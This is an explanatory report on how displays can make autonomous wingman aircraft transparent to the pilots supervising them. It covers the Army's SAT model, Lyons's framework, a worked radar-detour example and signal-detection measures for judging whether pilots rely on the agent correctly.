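# Agent Transparency for Pilots Supervising Autonomous Aircraft: What to Show and When

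## What a pilot supervising autonomous aircraft has to judge

Agent transparency is the degree to which a display lets a person understand what an agent intends to do, why, how well it is performing and what results it expects. An agent here is software that chooses actions or recommends plans for an uncrewed vehicle, or that assists a pilot directly. In the 2010s, researchers at the US Army and Air Force laboratories began to work out what such a display should contain for one person supervising several vehicles. That person must judge, sometimes within seconds, whether to let an agent carry on.

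The most pressing case today is the uncrewed wingman, an autonomous jet that flies under the direction of a pilot in another aircraft. The US Air Force calls it a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA, and has ordered two designs into production, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril. It wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032, according to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026). It is not yet settled how many one pilot will direct. Trevithick cites past proposals ranging from three to eight per crewed fighter.

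### Directing without flying

The pilot of the crewed jet assigns the wingman a task, such as patrolling a stretch of sky, and the wingman's software works out the flying. The pilot then watches, and approves, corrects or takes over where necessary. Human-factors engineers call this supervisory control, and they were familiar with it from power stations, chemical plants and autopilots long before it was tried between fighter aircraft. They usually divide the supervisor's work into planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from what happened.

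Supervising autonomous aircraft is an operator's whole job in a control room, but a fighter pilot has to do it on top of other work. The F-22, which the Air Force has picked as the first aircraft to direct CCAs, has one seat, and its pilot is already flying the jet, working its sensors and weapons, and perhaps evading a missile.

A display can help most with diagnosis. Suppose a wingman breaks off its patrol and turns south. Its sensors may have detected a missile battery, or a faulty sensor may have reported one that isn't there. The turn looks the same on the pilot's map either way, but the pilot should leave the wingman alone if the battery is real and send it back if the sensor is faulty. To decide, the pilot needs to know what the agent was responding to, and watching the aircraft more closely won't reveal that.

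Supervisory control leaves the pilot to judge which aircraft to fight and whether the fight is worth having. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, an agent decisively beat a highly skilled fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight. The trials tested close-in flying against a single opponent, not whether an agent can make those judgements. The Belfer Center's *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* cites the result and still argues for keeping pilots in charge, on the grounds that people do not yet trust such systems, that AI systems suffer from delays and fabricated outputs, and that handing air combat to machines raises ethical objections.

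### What pilots have flown so far

The Air Force announced in July 2025 that the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E had each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries, which are low-cost uncrewed jets, in an air combat training exercise at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Hodges (2025), in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*, says the flight reduced pilot workload and improved situation awareness, but gives no measurement of either.

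That October, an F-22 pilot over the Nevada test range used a cockpit tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone that stands in for the newer types. Lockheed Martin (2025), which led the flight, spoke of "simple and intuitive interfaces". But when Michael Atwood, a vice president at General Atomics, flew in a jet with a drone-control tablet, he found it "really hard to fly the airplane" and keep track of the other aircraft as well, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. John Clark, then head of Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, thought touchscreens might be the fastest way to start experimenting but might not be what the Air Force ends up using. *Autonodyne’s Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* (Singsit, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a tablet had also been used in a demonstration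 of commands from an F-35 to an MQ-20.

The Fury reached this stage in October 2026, when an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A, its prototype. Crewed fighters had flown beside the CCA prototypes that summer, but without controlling them (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The pilot gave high-level directives, and the onboard software "interpreted and executed" them in real time (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). This interpretation makes the pilot's job hard, because the agent fills in details that the pilot did not choose and may not know about.

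In November, several CCAs running Shield AI's autonomy software, Hivemind, flew in formation and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, according to Stassis (2026) in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. The U.S. Air Force's April 2026 announcement, *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, describes an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California in which operational airmen ran every YFQ-44A sortie, with no engineer or test pilot at the controls.

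These flights show that a pilot can send an order to an autonomous jet and that the jet will carry it out. A demonstration in which everything works cannot test whether the pilot would notice an agent's mistake in time. The evidence on that comes mostly from simulators.

### How long a decision lasts

The orders vary widely in urgency. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes a flight from Edwards in which an F-22 pilot used a cockpit interface called Bashi to adjust an MQ-20's waypoints, set it flying combat air patrols, order tactical manoeuvres and assign simulated engagements. Speed limits the time available for each. A jet flying at a fairly ordinary 250 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in a minute, and two such jets flying head-on close the distance between them by 30 kilometres in the same time.

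The pilot usually has minutes to judge a change of plan. If a wingman proposes to move its patrol 60 kilometres east, the move will take four minutes, so the pilot can study the route, deal with something else and come back to it. If the pilot notices a mistake halfway, the wingman will have wasted fuel and lost position, but the pilot can usually still undo the mistake.

A pilot choosing between plans as an enemy approaches has only tens of seconds to decide. For example, the agent might offer two ways to divide the targets among the wingmen when the opposing aircraft are 20 kilometres away and closing head-on. Those aircraft would arrive in 40 seconds, and the choice is useful only if the pilot makes it early in that time. The pilot can compare a few facts about each plan, but doesn't have time to work through the agent's reasoning from the beginning.

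During a manoeuvre, the pilot has a few seconds at most to respond. Two jets flying head-on from a kilometre apart meet in two seconds. The pilot can't read an explanation in that time, and a correction sent over the data link may arrive after the situation has changed. The pilot therefore has to make the judgement earlier, when deciding what the agent may do without approval.

A 2024 Lockheed Martin test divided the work this way, leaving the slower choice of whom to attack to a human and the faster choices to software. TWZ's *Skunk Works Tests See AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* reports that a human "battle manager" in an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two L-29 jets standing in for drones. The AI then flew the engagement against two mock enemies, sending its commands straight to the jets' autopilots.

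One mission can involve all of these speeds. A wingman on a quiet patrol picks up a contact, proposes an intercept, and a minute later is turning hard. The route options and fuel forecasts that suited the patrol now clutter the pilot's display.

### Knowing what is going on

To judge an agent's proposal, a pilot needs a reasonably accurate picture of the situation in which the agent proposes to act. Psychologists and engineers call this situation awareness. The standard account comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who defined the term in 1988 and developed the definition into a full theory in 1995. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still starts from her definition, which has three stages: perceiving the relevant things in the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future.

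When a wingman is low on fuel, the pilot first has to perceive that it has left its patrol and that its fuel reading is down. Comprehension is realising that the two are connected because the wingman is heading for a tanker. Projection is seeing that the northern flank will be open for the next ten minutes and that someone needs to cover it. A pilot can succeed at one stage and fail at the next, for example by noticing the turn and the fuel reading without connecting them, or by connecting them without thinking about the flank. The levels of display content in the Army's 2014 Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model are based on these stages.

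An autonomous wingman also gives the pilot more to be aware of. Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teams* distinguishes awareness of the task, of the agent, and of the teamwork between pilot and agent. A pilot can know exactly where the enemy is without knowing that the wingman has lost half its sensors, or know that the wingman is working perfectly but be wrong about which of them is supposed to be covering the flank.

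People who monitor automation for long periods tend to lose track of the situation, partly because of poor displays, partly because they become complacent and their attention flags, and partly because they are no longer doing the task themselves. Human-factors researchers call this being "out of the loop", and it has contributed to major accidents in aviation, on power grids and in oil drilling. This is a problem for any scheme in which the pilot steps in only when something goes wrong, because that is when the pilot knows least about the situation.

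Giving the pilot more to do does not help if the pilot is already overloaded. Workload is the mental effort a task demands, and it does not necessarily rise and fall with awareness. A bored supervisor may have a low workload and only a vague idea of what the aircraft are doing, while a busy one may know exactly. The current concern in the cockpit is overload. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference on 1 December 2026 that cognitive load was already overwhelming operators in real time. Trevithick, who reported the remarks, lists this among the problems the Air Force must address before it can field any CCAs operationally.

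### Relying on the agent by the right amount

Good awareness is useful only if it leads the pilot to accept the agent's sound proposals and reject the bad ones. Parasuraman and Riley gave the two possible errors their standard names in 1997, using "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for neglect of it. When an agent advises a pilot, misuse means following wrong advice and disuse means rejecting correct advice.

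Misuse and disuse of automation both have a long record. As examples of misuse, Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe an Airbus crew who trusted their autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a broken navigation system carry them off course until they ran aground. As an example of disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who would not use automatic controllers and so lost the benefit of them. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, note that operators often both misuse and disuse automation.

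Disuse can be a reasonable response to experience. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, which become common when designers overlook how rare the event is that they are trying to detect. For example, a wingman might check constantly for missile launches, catch 99 per cent of them, and raise a false alarm on only 1 per cent of the checks when there is no launch. If there is a launch in one check out of a thousand, then 100,000 checks will produce 99 true warnings and 999 false ones, so about ten warnings in eleven will be false. A pilot would have good reason to distrust these warnings, but a pilot who learns to ignore them will also ignore the true ones.

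Calibration is the remedy for both failures. Lee and See define it as the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and what the automation can do. In their account, overtrust leads to misuse and distrust leads to disuse. They distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, because other factors also affect reliance. A pilot who distrusts an agent may still follow its advice because there is no time to check it. Studies of supervisors therefore examine both trust and whether a person's reliance on the agent matches its reliability in the case at hand.

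Suppose an agent's advice is right 80 times in 100. A pilot who accepts all of it makes 80 good decisions. Another pilot tries to match the agent's reliability by accepting 80 per cent of its advice, picked at random. On average, that pilot accepts 64 of the 80 good proposals and rejects 4 of the 20 bad ones, making 68 good decisions. To do better than 80, a pilot needs some way to tell which proposals are bad, and an overall reliability figure does not provide one.

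Lee and See use the term "specificity" for the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or mode instead of to the system as a whole. A pilot might sensibly trust an autonomous wingman's navigation completely and its identification of distant aircraft hardly at all. A display that merely makes pilots more trusting will reduce disuse but increase misuse. If the agent is usually right, the average result may improve while the pilot gets worse at catching the errors that supervision is meant to catch.

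### The price of an explanation

The agent's reasons, the sensor readings behind them and its estimate of success could each help the pilot tell a bad proposal from a good one. But each also takes time to read, which the pilot could spend looking at something else.

The time a pilot spends on decisions grows with the number of aircraft. If each wingman requires one decision every two minutes, and the pilot needs ten seconds to read and answer it, three wingmen take up 30 seconds out of every 120. Eight take up 80 seconds, or two thirds of the pilot's time. If each decision also comes with an explanation that takes five seconds to read, the total for three wingmen rises to 45 seconds, which may be manageable. The total for eight rises to the full 120, which leaves the pilot no time to fly the F-22.

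Cropsey draws a comparison with the telephone, a very complex device that its owner works by touch. He wants the pilot's decisions to be largely intuitive, and fears that otherwise "we risk drowning people in the data". That standard is appealing, but a pilot, unlike a telephone's owner, may have to judge a recommendation to fire a missile that is based on a faulty sensor. A screen with only a proposal and an approve button is simple, but it leaves the pilot to decide from a general impression of how good the agent is. The designer has to find the few facts that would change the pilot's mind and show them early enough for the pilot to act on them. A reason that takes eight seconds to read may be worth showing when a wingman proposes to move its patrol, but in a manoeuvre the aircraft will have passed each other before the pilot finishes reading it.

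## Choosing what the agent should reveal: the Army and Air Force frameworks

In 2013, the US Air Force Research Laboratory published a list of what an agent should show its supervisor. A group led from the US Army Research Laboratory published another in April 2014, the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which has dominated research on the subject since. Both lists name kinds of information, such as the agent's reasons, but the designer still has to work out which reasons a pilot needs for a particular manoeuvre.

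### The Army's three levels

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) treat transparency as a quality of the display, not of the software behind it. They sort the information that makes a display transparent into three levels.

Level 1 is what the agent is doing: its current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. One example is IMPACT, a prototype that would let one person direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles by calling "plays", which are templates for common manoeuvres. Level 1 for IMPACT includes each vehicle's route, fuel, speed, altitude and part in the play.

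Level 2 explains why the agent is doing it, including the constraints and opportunities it took into account. If the agent sends a distant vehicle to look at a target when another is closer, the operator may suspect a mistake. Chen and colleagues borrow a solution from the designers Kilgore and Voshell, who suggested drawing a vehicle's icon larger the sooner the vehicle could arrive, and fainter the less its equipment suited the job. A large, faint icon for the nearest vehicle shows at a glance that the agent passed it over because its equipment was less suitable.

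Level 3 is what the agent expects to happen: the consequences, the time to finish, the chance of success, and how uncertain these estimates are. It also includes anything that makes a forecast less reliable, such as an old weather report.

Two of the model's three sources are Endsley's three stages of situation awareness, which give it its structure, and Rao and Georgeff's 1995 account of agents in artificial intelligence. That account describes a program by its beliefs (what it takes to be true of the world), its desires (the states it is meant to bring about) and its intentions (the plans it has committed to). These terms name parts of a program and don't imply that it has a mind, but they help a designer identify what could be displayed. If a faulty sensor reports a missile battery that isn't there, the wingman's belief is wrong, and a display showing only its intention would hide the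 error.

The remaining source is Lee and See's work on trust, which named three things a person needs to know about automation. Purpose is what its designers built it for, process is how its algorithm works and whether that suits the task, and performance is how reliable it is. Lee later proposed showing all three, with their history, in a simple graphic. Chen and colleagues put the current state of all three in Level 1 and list performance history under both Level 2 and Level 3, so purpose, process and performance do not correspond to Levels 1, 2 and 3.

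### Two statements that often go missing

In Endsley's theory, each stage of awareness builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues describe their levels as different aspects of transparency and expressly do not claim that they build on each other in this way. They suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome (Levels 1 and 3), without the reasons.

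In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) call the transparency levels independent. This may be especially useful for a fighter pilot, because it implies that a display could show the agent's action (Level 1) and the expected outcome (Level 3) without the reasons (Level 2). But in the Army's ground-robot and planning experiments that they review, participants saw only Level 1, Levels 1 and 2, or all three. Nobody saw the action and the outcome without the reasons, so those experiments cannot show whether a pilot could do without them.

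Chen and colleagues want a transparent display to help people match their trust to the agent's reliability. If the agent is unreliable, a good display should reveal this, and trust should fall. They therefore do not expect more transparency to increase trust in general.

The 2018 review by Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, however, cites evidence that people may come to trust a less reliable agent more when it displays its uncertainty, because they learn that it can identify its own limits. Both ideas can be true if the pilot trusts the doubtful recommendation less and the agent's warnings more. A precise forecast can also be persuasive even when it is inaccurate. Chen (2021), in *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*, lists an Australian finding that Level 3 information may lead people to over-trust an unreliable agent.

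### The 2018 revision

In the original SAT model, information flows one way, from agent to operator. The revised Dynamic SAT model makes the exchange two-way and continuous.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues explain the continuous part with an imaginary vehicle that has to visit a tree and then a sign. Its choice to go to the tree determines which obstacles matter and which outcomes it predicts. They call this the feed-forward loop. On the way to the sign, the vehicle gets stuck in mud. Because its prediction has failed, it adopts a new goal of getting out of the mud, which changes its reasons and forecasts. The path back from a failed prediction to a new plan is the feedback loop. For a designer, this means that the three levels go out of date together. If the proposed route changes but the arrival time on the screen does not, the pilot is reading a forecast for the old route.

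The two-way part lets the operator influence the agent's planning. Suppose the agent has planned around three constraints, and the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them doesn't matter. The operator can tell the agent to ignore it and plan again. Without a display of reasons, the operator might never realise that the agent was avoiding something unimportant. The reasons shown at Level 2 therefore help a pilot to catch a bad plan and also to repair it instead of refusing it.

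How the pilot would do this in practice is less clear. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest adding a chat box to their planning simulation, which would require either extensive training or software that can interpret ordinary language well. A chat box may suit someone at a desk, but a pilot flying a jet can hardly type. They also hypothesized that a two-way exchange could provide the benefits of transparency without overloading people with information, but the experiments in their review did not test this.

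Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, agree that the original model neglected the agent's own awareness of the situation. In their view, transparency helps because the human and the agent come to work from a common mental model, and the revision still misses this. A pilot and a wingman can exchange many messages and still misunderstand each other if the pilot takes "area searched" to mean that nothing is there, while the wingman's software uses it to mean that the aircraft has flown over the area.

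### What the Air Force framework adds

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, asks more broadly what a person and a robot each need to know about the other. He defines a robot as any system that must operate autonomously in a changing and uncertain environment, which includes an autonomous wingman. He divides this information into six "models", four about the robot and its surroundings and two about the human and the team.

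The intentional model covers the robot's purpose and the general principles by which it acts, including whether it can override a human order and when it might do so.

The task model covers the robot's current goal, its progress, its capabilities and its errors. Lyons gives the example of a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. The hovering makes sense if the display shows that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but it points to a fault if the robot is supposed to be returning to base. The task model also covers how reliable the robot is in current conditions. For example, its sensor may detect signs of life poorly in mountains.

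The analytical model describes how the robot makes decisions. For example, an operator who knows that a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors can take over more of the navigation after learning that someone has tampered with the sensors.

The environment model covers terrain, weather, threats and time limits. For example, a robot may climb to escape hostile fire. If the display also shows that its sensors work less well from higher up, the human can put less weight on the robot's reports.

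The other two models concern the human. The teamwork model shows which tasks belong to the human and which to the robot, and how much autonomy the robot currently has. The human state model covers the person's workload, emotions and fatigue as the system senses them. A system that detected overload might recommend that it take on more of the work.

Lyons would leave some of this off the screen, because he thinks training is a good way to teach people the robot's purpose and how it analyses information. Pilots can learn on the ground whatever stays the same from one flight to the next. The display can then be kept for what has changed, which helps a pilot who has only seconds to read it. Lyons also warns that studies in which novices use a robot briefly need careful interpretation, since a deep understanding of the robot could change how people rely on it. A student who first used the agent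 an hour ago may need explanations that a trained pilot would find tedious, or may miss a clue that the pilot would catch.

A year later, Lyons and Havig (2014), in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*, grouped the six models under shared intent and shared awareness. They argue that in military work, the most important intent to share may be why a robot has departed from its original plan and what will follow from the change. They caution that irrelevant or excessive information can make people more uncertain. Some of their other suggestions, such as gaze or a display of guilt, suit a robot that people meet face to face better than a jet 50 kilometres away.

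### The two frameworks side by side

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science organisation, presents both frameworks as guides to what a system should communicate to its operator. Both include the current task and the reasons for it, but they differ on what else to include.

| What the supervisor may need to know | SAT model (2014) | Lyons (2013) |
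|---|---|---|
| What the agent is for, and whether it may override an order | Current goal only | Intentional model |
| What it is doing now | Level 1 | Task model |
| How it reached its decision | Level 2 | Analytical model |
| Terrain, weather and threats | Level 1 as conditions, Level 2 as constraints | Environment model |
| What it expects to happen | Level 3 | No heading of its own |
| How far to rely on it here | Level 3 | Task model |
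| Who does what | Missing until the 2018 revision | Teamwork model |
| Whether the human is tired or overloaded | Missing | Human state model |
| What to teach before the mission | Mainly how to read predictions and their uncertainty | Mainly the intentional and analytical models |

The Air Force framework has no heading for forecasts, and the original SAT model left out the division of work. The first gap is more serious for a single decision, because a pilot who approves a change of route is choosing its consequences, but the second may matter more over a whole mission. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues added the division of work to the SAT model in 2018, drawing on Lyons.

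### A word with two opposite meanings

"Transparent" has two nearly opposite meanings. Engineers who work on remote control and computer networks call a system transparent when it is so well designed that its user seems to be dealing directly with the task. The Army and Air Force researchers use the word for a system whose workings are visible. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson (2020) compare four frameworks that use this second meaning, which they specify in their title, *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models*. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart find a similar ambiguity in public debate about AI.

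Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call the two senses "seeing-into" and "seeing-through", and propose "apparency" as a clearer name for seeing-into. Their report is for the nuclear industry, but their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its larger engines made the aircraft more likely to pitch up too steeply, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. Boeing presumed pilots would never need to intervene and left MCAS out of the flight crew manual. On two flights, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and the pilots fought a system they could not understand until the aircraft crashed.

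Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that every automatic function needs a display. Electronic stability control corrects a skidding car silently, and it saves thousands of lives a year. Similarly, a pilot supervising an autonomous wingman doesn't need a report of each small correction that keeps it level, but does need to know when it plans to abandon its search.

Even researchers who use "transparency" to mean seeing into the agent define it differently. Bhaskara cites studies that define it as understanding why an agent acted, how reliable it is, what errors it tends to make, or what it intends to do. A display that is excellent for one of these purposes could be useless for another.

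Skraaning and colleagues argue that researchers have not applied the SAT model consistently. They found the same kind of content at different levels in different displays, even within the Army laboratory that created the model. For example, Chen and colleagues mention an old weather report under Level 3, as a limit on the agent's forecast, but researchers in the Army's later convoy experiments added the age of a report as extra Level 2 information, part of the agent's reasoning. A finding that "more Level 2" helped or hurt therefore applies to the particular facts shown and may not carry over to another display with the same label. Skraaning and colleagues judged the evidence too inconsistent to validate the model.

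Chen's 2021 presentation is the nearest thing to a reply. It keeps the 2014 definition and turns the levels into plain questions: what is going on and what is the agent trying to achieve; why is it doing it; and what should the operator expect to happen? Chen summarises the research as showing better performance with no significant increase in workload, and cites Skraaning and Jamieson only under future research, on workload. Their experiments raise a larger doubt, about the performance benefits themselves. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found benefits when automation controlled individual components, but could not reproduce them when it took over whole procedures, which is closer to what a wingman does. The plain questions make the levels easier to remember but don't resolve the inconsistency, since "The weather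 report is an hour old" could answer either "why?" or "what should I expect?"

### A detour around a radar

Suppose an uncrewed wingman is flying east at 250 metres a second along a search leg, one straight pass in a pattern that covers a sector. A radar switches on 40 kilometres directly ahead. The wingman proposes to swing south around the radar and rejoin the leg 40 kilometres past it. The detour goes by way of a point 30 kilometres south of the radar and comes within 24 kilometres of it. It is 100 kilometres long, compared with 80 for the straight path.

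A display based on the SAT model might show eight items. The right-hand column gives the Air Force framework heading that each would fall under.

| SAT level | Item on the display | Lyons's heading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Now: eastbound on search leg 3 of 5 | Task |
| 1 | Proposal: leave the leg, pass south of the radar, rejoin 80 km further on | Task |
| 2 | Trigger: radar ahead, detected by the wingman's own receiver | Environment |
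| 2 | Constraint: stay outside the radar's estimated reach of 20 km | Environment |
| 2 | Alternative ruled out: the northern route crosses a no-fly zone | Analytical |
| 3 | Result: back on the leg in 6 min 40 s, 80 s late, with 80 km unsearched | None |
| 3 | Chance of passing undetected: 80 to 95 per cent | Task, in part |
| 3, uncertainty | Radar may be a larger type with a reach of 25 km | Task, in part |

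The chance of passing undetected is given as a range, and as the chance of success rather than failure. Both choices follow suggestions from Chen and colleagues, who concede that research on how to display uncertainty is far from clear. They prefer stating the chance of success because people facing a loss tend to gamble to avoid it. Percentages can also mislead near the extremes. A rise from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, but it cuts the chance of failure from one in 20 to one in 100.

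The last item is most likely to change the pilot's mind. If the pilot knows from the morning's briefing that the enemy has moved in the larger radar, the pilot will see that a route passing 24 kilometres away is too close. Refusing the detour would be worse, because the wingman would continue straight towards the radar. With the two-way exchange in the 2018 revision, the pilot could tell the agent to assume the larger type. The agent might then propose a route through a point 42 kilometres south of the radar. This route would come no closer to the radar than about 29 kilometres and would bring the wingman back 2 minutes 24 seconds late instead of 80 seconds late.

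If time is short, the designer could drop the three Level 2 items, as Chen and colleagues suggest. The pilot would still see where the wingman proposes to go, the drawbacks of the detour and how likely it is to work. The pilot would also see part of the reason, because the proposal mentions a radar, but not that the warning comes only from the wingman's own receiver. The pilot would need to check that fact if the receiver has been unreliable. Without it, the pilot can judge whether the detour is worth its drawbacks but not whether the radar is real.

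The Air Force framework would move some of the explanation to training before the flight. The pilot would learn how the wingman identifies radars, how often it confuses the two types, and whether it may leave a search leg without permission. During the flight, the system would use its human state model to take into account that the pilot was busy evading a missile when the request arrived.

The teamwork model would add two items to the list of eight. The first is what the wingman will do if the pilot doesn't answer, because on its present course it will reach the estimated edge of the radar's coverage in 80 seconds. The second is who will search the 80 kilometres that the detour skips. Without this, the pilot could approve a faultless detour and leave that stretch unsearched.

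## Deciding how success will be measured

A designer who has built the eight-item display for the radar detour needs to know whether pilots judge the wingman more accurately with it than with a plain display that shows only the proposal. To find out, the designer needs a way to score pilots on decisions where someone knows whether the agent was right, which in practice means using a simulator. Asking pilots which display they prefer doesn't measure how accurately they judge.

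### Five ways a decision can turn out

Chen and colleagues (2014) describe the possible outcomes in terms from signal detection theory, which began as a way to tell real radar echoes from noise. In their report, the "signal" is correct advice.

| Agent | Human | Use of the agent | Signal detection term | Trust it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Proper use | Hit | Calibrated |
| Right | Overrides | Disuse | Miss | Distrust |
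| Wrong | Overrides and corrects it | Proper disuse | Correct rejection | Calibrated |
| Wrong | Accepts | Misuse | False alarm | Overtrust |
| Wrong | Overrides, but with another mistake | Error | Error | Error |

A "false alarm" in this table is the human's mistake in accepting wrong advice, unlike the false missile warnings that an agent might raise.

Many experiments cannot produce the outcome in the last row because they offer only two plans, one of which is right, so anyone who rejects the wrong plan automatically gets the right one. A pilot who rejects a wrong plan has no guarantee of getting a right one. For instance, refusing the radar detour leaves the wingman flying straight at the radar.

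It is risky to infer an attitude from a single decision, as in the last column, because only the pattern over many decisions can show calibration. If the agent is right 75 times in 100, a person who accepts everything without looking will be labeled "calibrated" 75 times.

The matrix also leaves out what the person would have done without the agent. If a pilot has already chosen the southern route when the agent recommends it, the pilot scores a hit even though the advice changed nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) avoids this by recording the person's own decision before showing the advice. Over-reliance then means giving up a right decision for wrong advice, and correct reliance means giving up a wrong decision for right advice. This isolates the agent's influence, but it makes people work out an answer first, which a pilot with 40 seconds to decide may never do.

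### Telling right advice from wrong

Two rates summarise most of the matrix. H is the share of right advice that the person accepts, and F is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. In a two-plan experiment the person catches the remaining share of the agent's errors, 1 − F. Sensitivity and acceptance bias combine the two rates in different ways:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

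The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, while z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance on this scale between the rate of accepting right advice and the rate of accepting wrong advice. It is 0 when the two rates are equal, whether both are 20 per cent or 90 per cent. Acceptance bias, c, is 0 when a person accepts right advice as often as they reject wrong advice, and negative when they lean towards agreeing.

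Suppose pilots make 100 decisions with each of two displays, and the agent is right in 75 of them.

| | Plain display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 of 75 (H = 0.80) | 69 of 75 (H = 0.92) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 of 25 (F = 0.40) | 10 of 25 (F = 0.40) |
| Errors caught | 15 | 15 |
| Good decisions | 75 | 84 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | about 1.1 | about 1.7 |
| Acceptance bias, c | −0.29 | −0.58 |

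Sensitivity has risen by half and the pilots make nine more good decisions, but they catch no more of the agent's errors. The fuller display has reduced disuse and left misuse unchanged, a pattern that has also appeared in several real experiments. The change in bias comes from the same rise in H, because with F fixed, any rise in z(H) raises d′ by the same amount and lowers c by half as much. When a paper reports both better sensitivity and a stronger tendency to agree, the two results may reflect a single change, and the reader needs H and F to find out.

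A third display might leave H at 0.80 but bring F down to 0.20. Its d′ is also about 1.7, so it ties with the fuller display on sensitivity. Pilots using it would make 80 good decisions instead of 84. They would wrongly reject nine more good proposals but catch 20 bad ones instead of 15. The third display is therefore better if accepting a bad proposal is more than 1.8 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, as is probably the case for a recommendation to fire a missile.

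Total accuracy can mislead in the same way. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which applies these two measures to AI advice generally, reports that a tendency to accept advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the human and can hurt it when the human is more accurate. In the invented example, pilots with the plain display could agree more often without any change in sensitivity, accepting 94 per cent of right advice and 68 per cent of wrong advice. They would make about 79 good decisions instead of 75, but catch 8 errors instead of 15. If the display is meant to help pilots catch errors, the designer should set a target for F before the experiment begins.

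The formulas don't work for rates of 0 or 1, because z is infinite there. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), students made 100 decisions with each of two displays. The researchers replaced a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials of that kind, so a student who accepted none of the 25 wrong proposals would get an F of 0.02. They also put harmless errors in a tenth of the right proposals, so that students couldn't do well by rejecting a plan as soon as they saw any mistake.

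The agent in that experiment was wrong a quarter of the time, which gave researchers plenty of errors to count. A wingman fit for service should err far less often. At one error in 100, each student would have seen only one wrong proposal per display, after perhaps dozens of correct ones in a row, and might well have stopped checking by then. Catch rates measured with an agent that is often wrong are therefore likely to overstate how well the display helps pilots catch errors in service.

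### Finding out what the pilot knew

H and F measure what people decided, but a pilot can reject a bad plan for a bad reason, so researchers also test situation awareness. In the best-known method, Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they freeze a simulation at moments the participant can't predict, hide the display and ask questions about it. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) used SAGAT with 24 Army aviators who were doing four cockpit-like tasks at once, with software sometimes taking over some of them. When the screen went white, the aviators answered questions such as which warning lights had been showing and which tasks the software had recently been doing.

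Freeze probes have a good record. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of such methods, the freeze probe SAGAT detected the expected difference in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 that used it as intended. However, these figures measure how often results agreed with researchers' theories, so they are reliable only to the extent that those theories were correct.

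The choice of questions can affect both how participants behave and what their scores mean. In *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020), 13 of the 24 questions depended on information in one kind of pop-up window, and the researchers suspected that this was why participants kept those windows open for so long. One of Vogl and colleagues' projection questions was how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which has little to do with flying. In a transparency experiment, if the fuller display prints "back on the leg in 6 min 40 s" and the question is when the wingman will be back, a higher score may show only that participants can read the answer. It is better to ask something the pilot has to work out, such as which stretch will go unsearched.

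Evaluators can't freeze a real flight to question the pilot. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* describes an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, in which the pilot answers questions while the task continues. However, answering is extra work for the pilot, and each question gives a clue about where to look.

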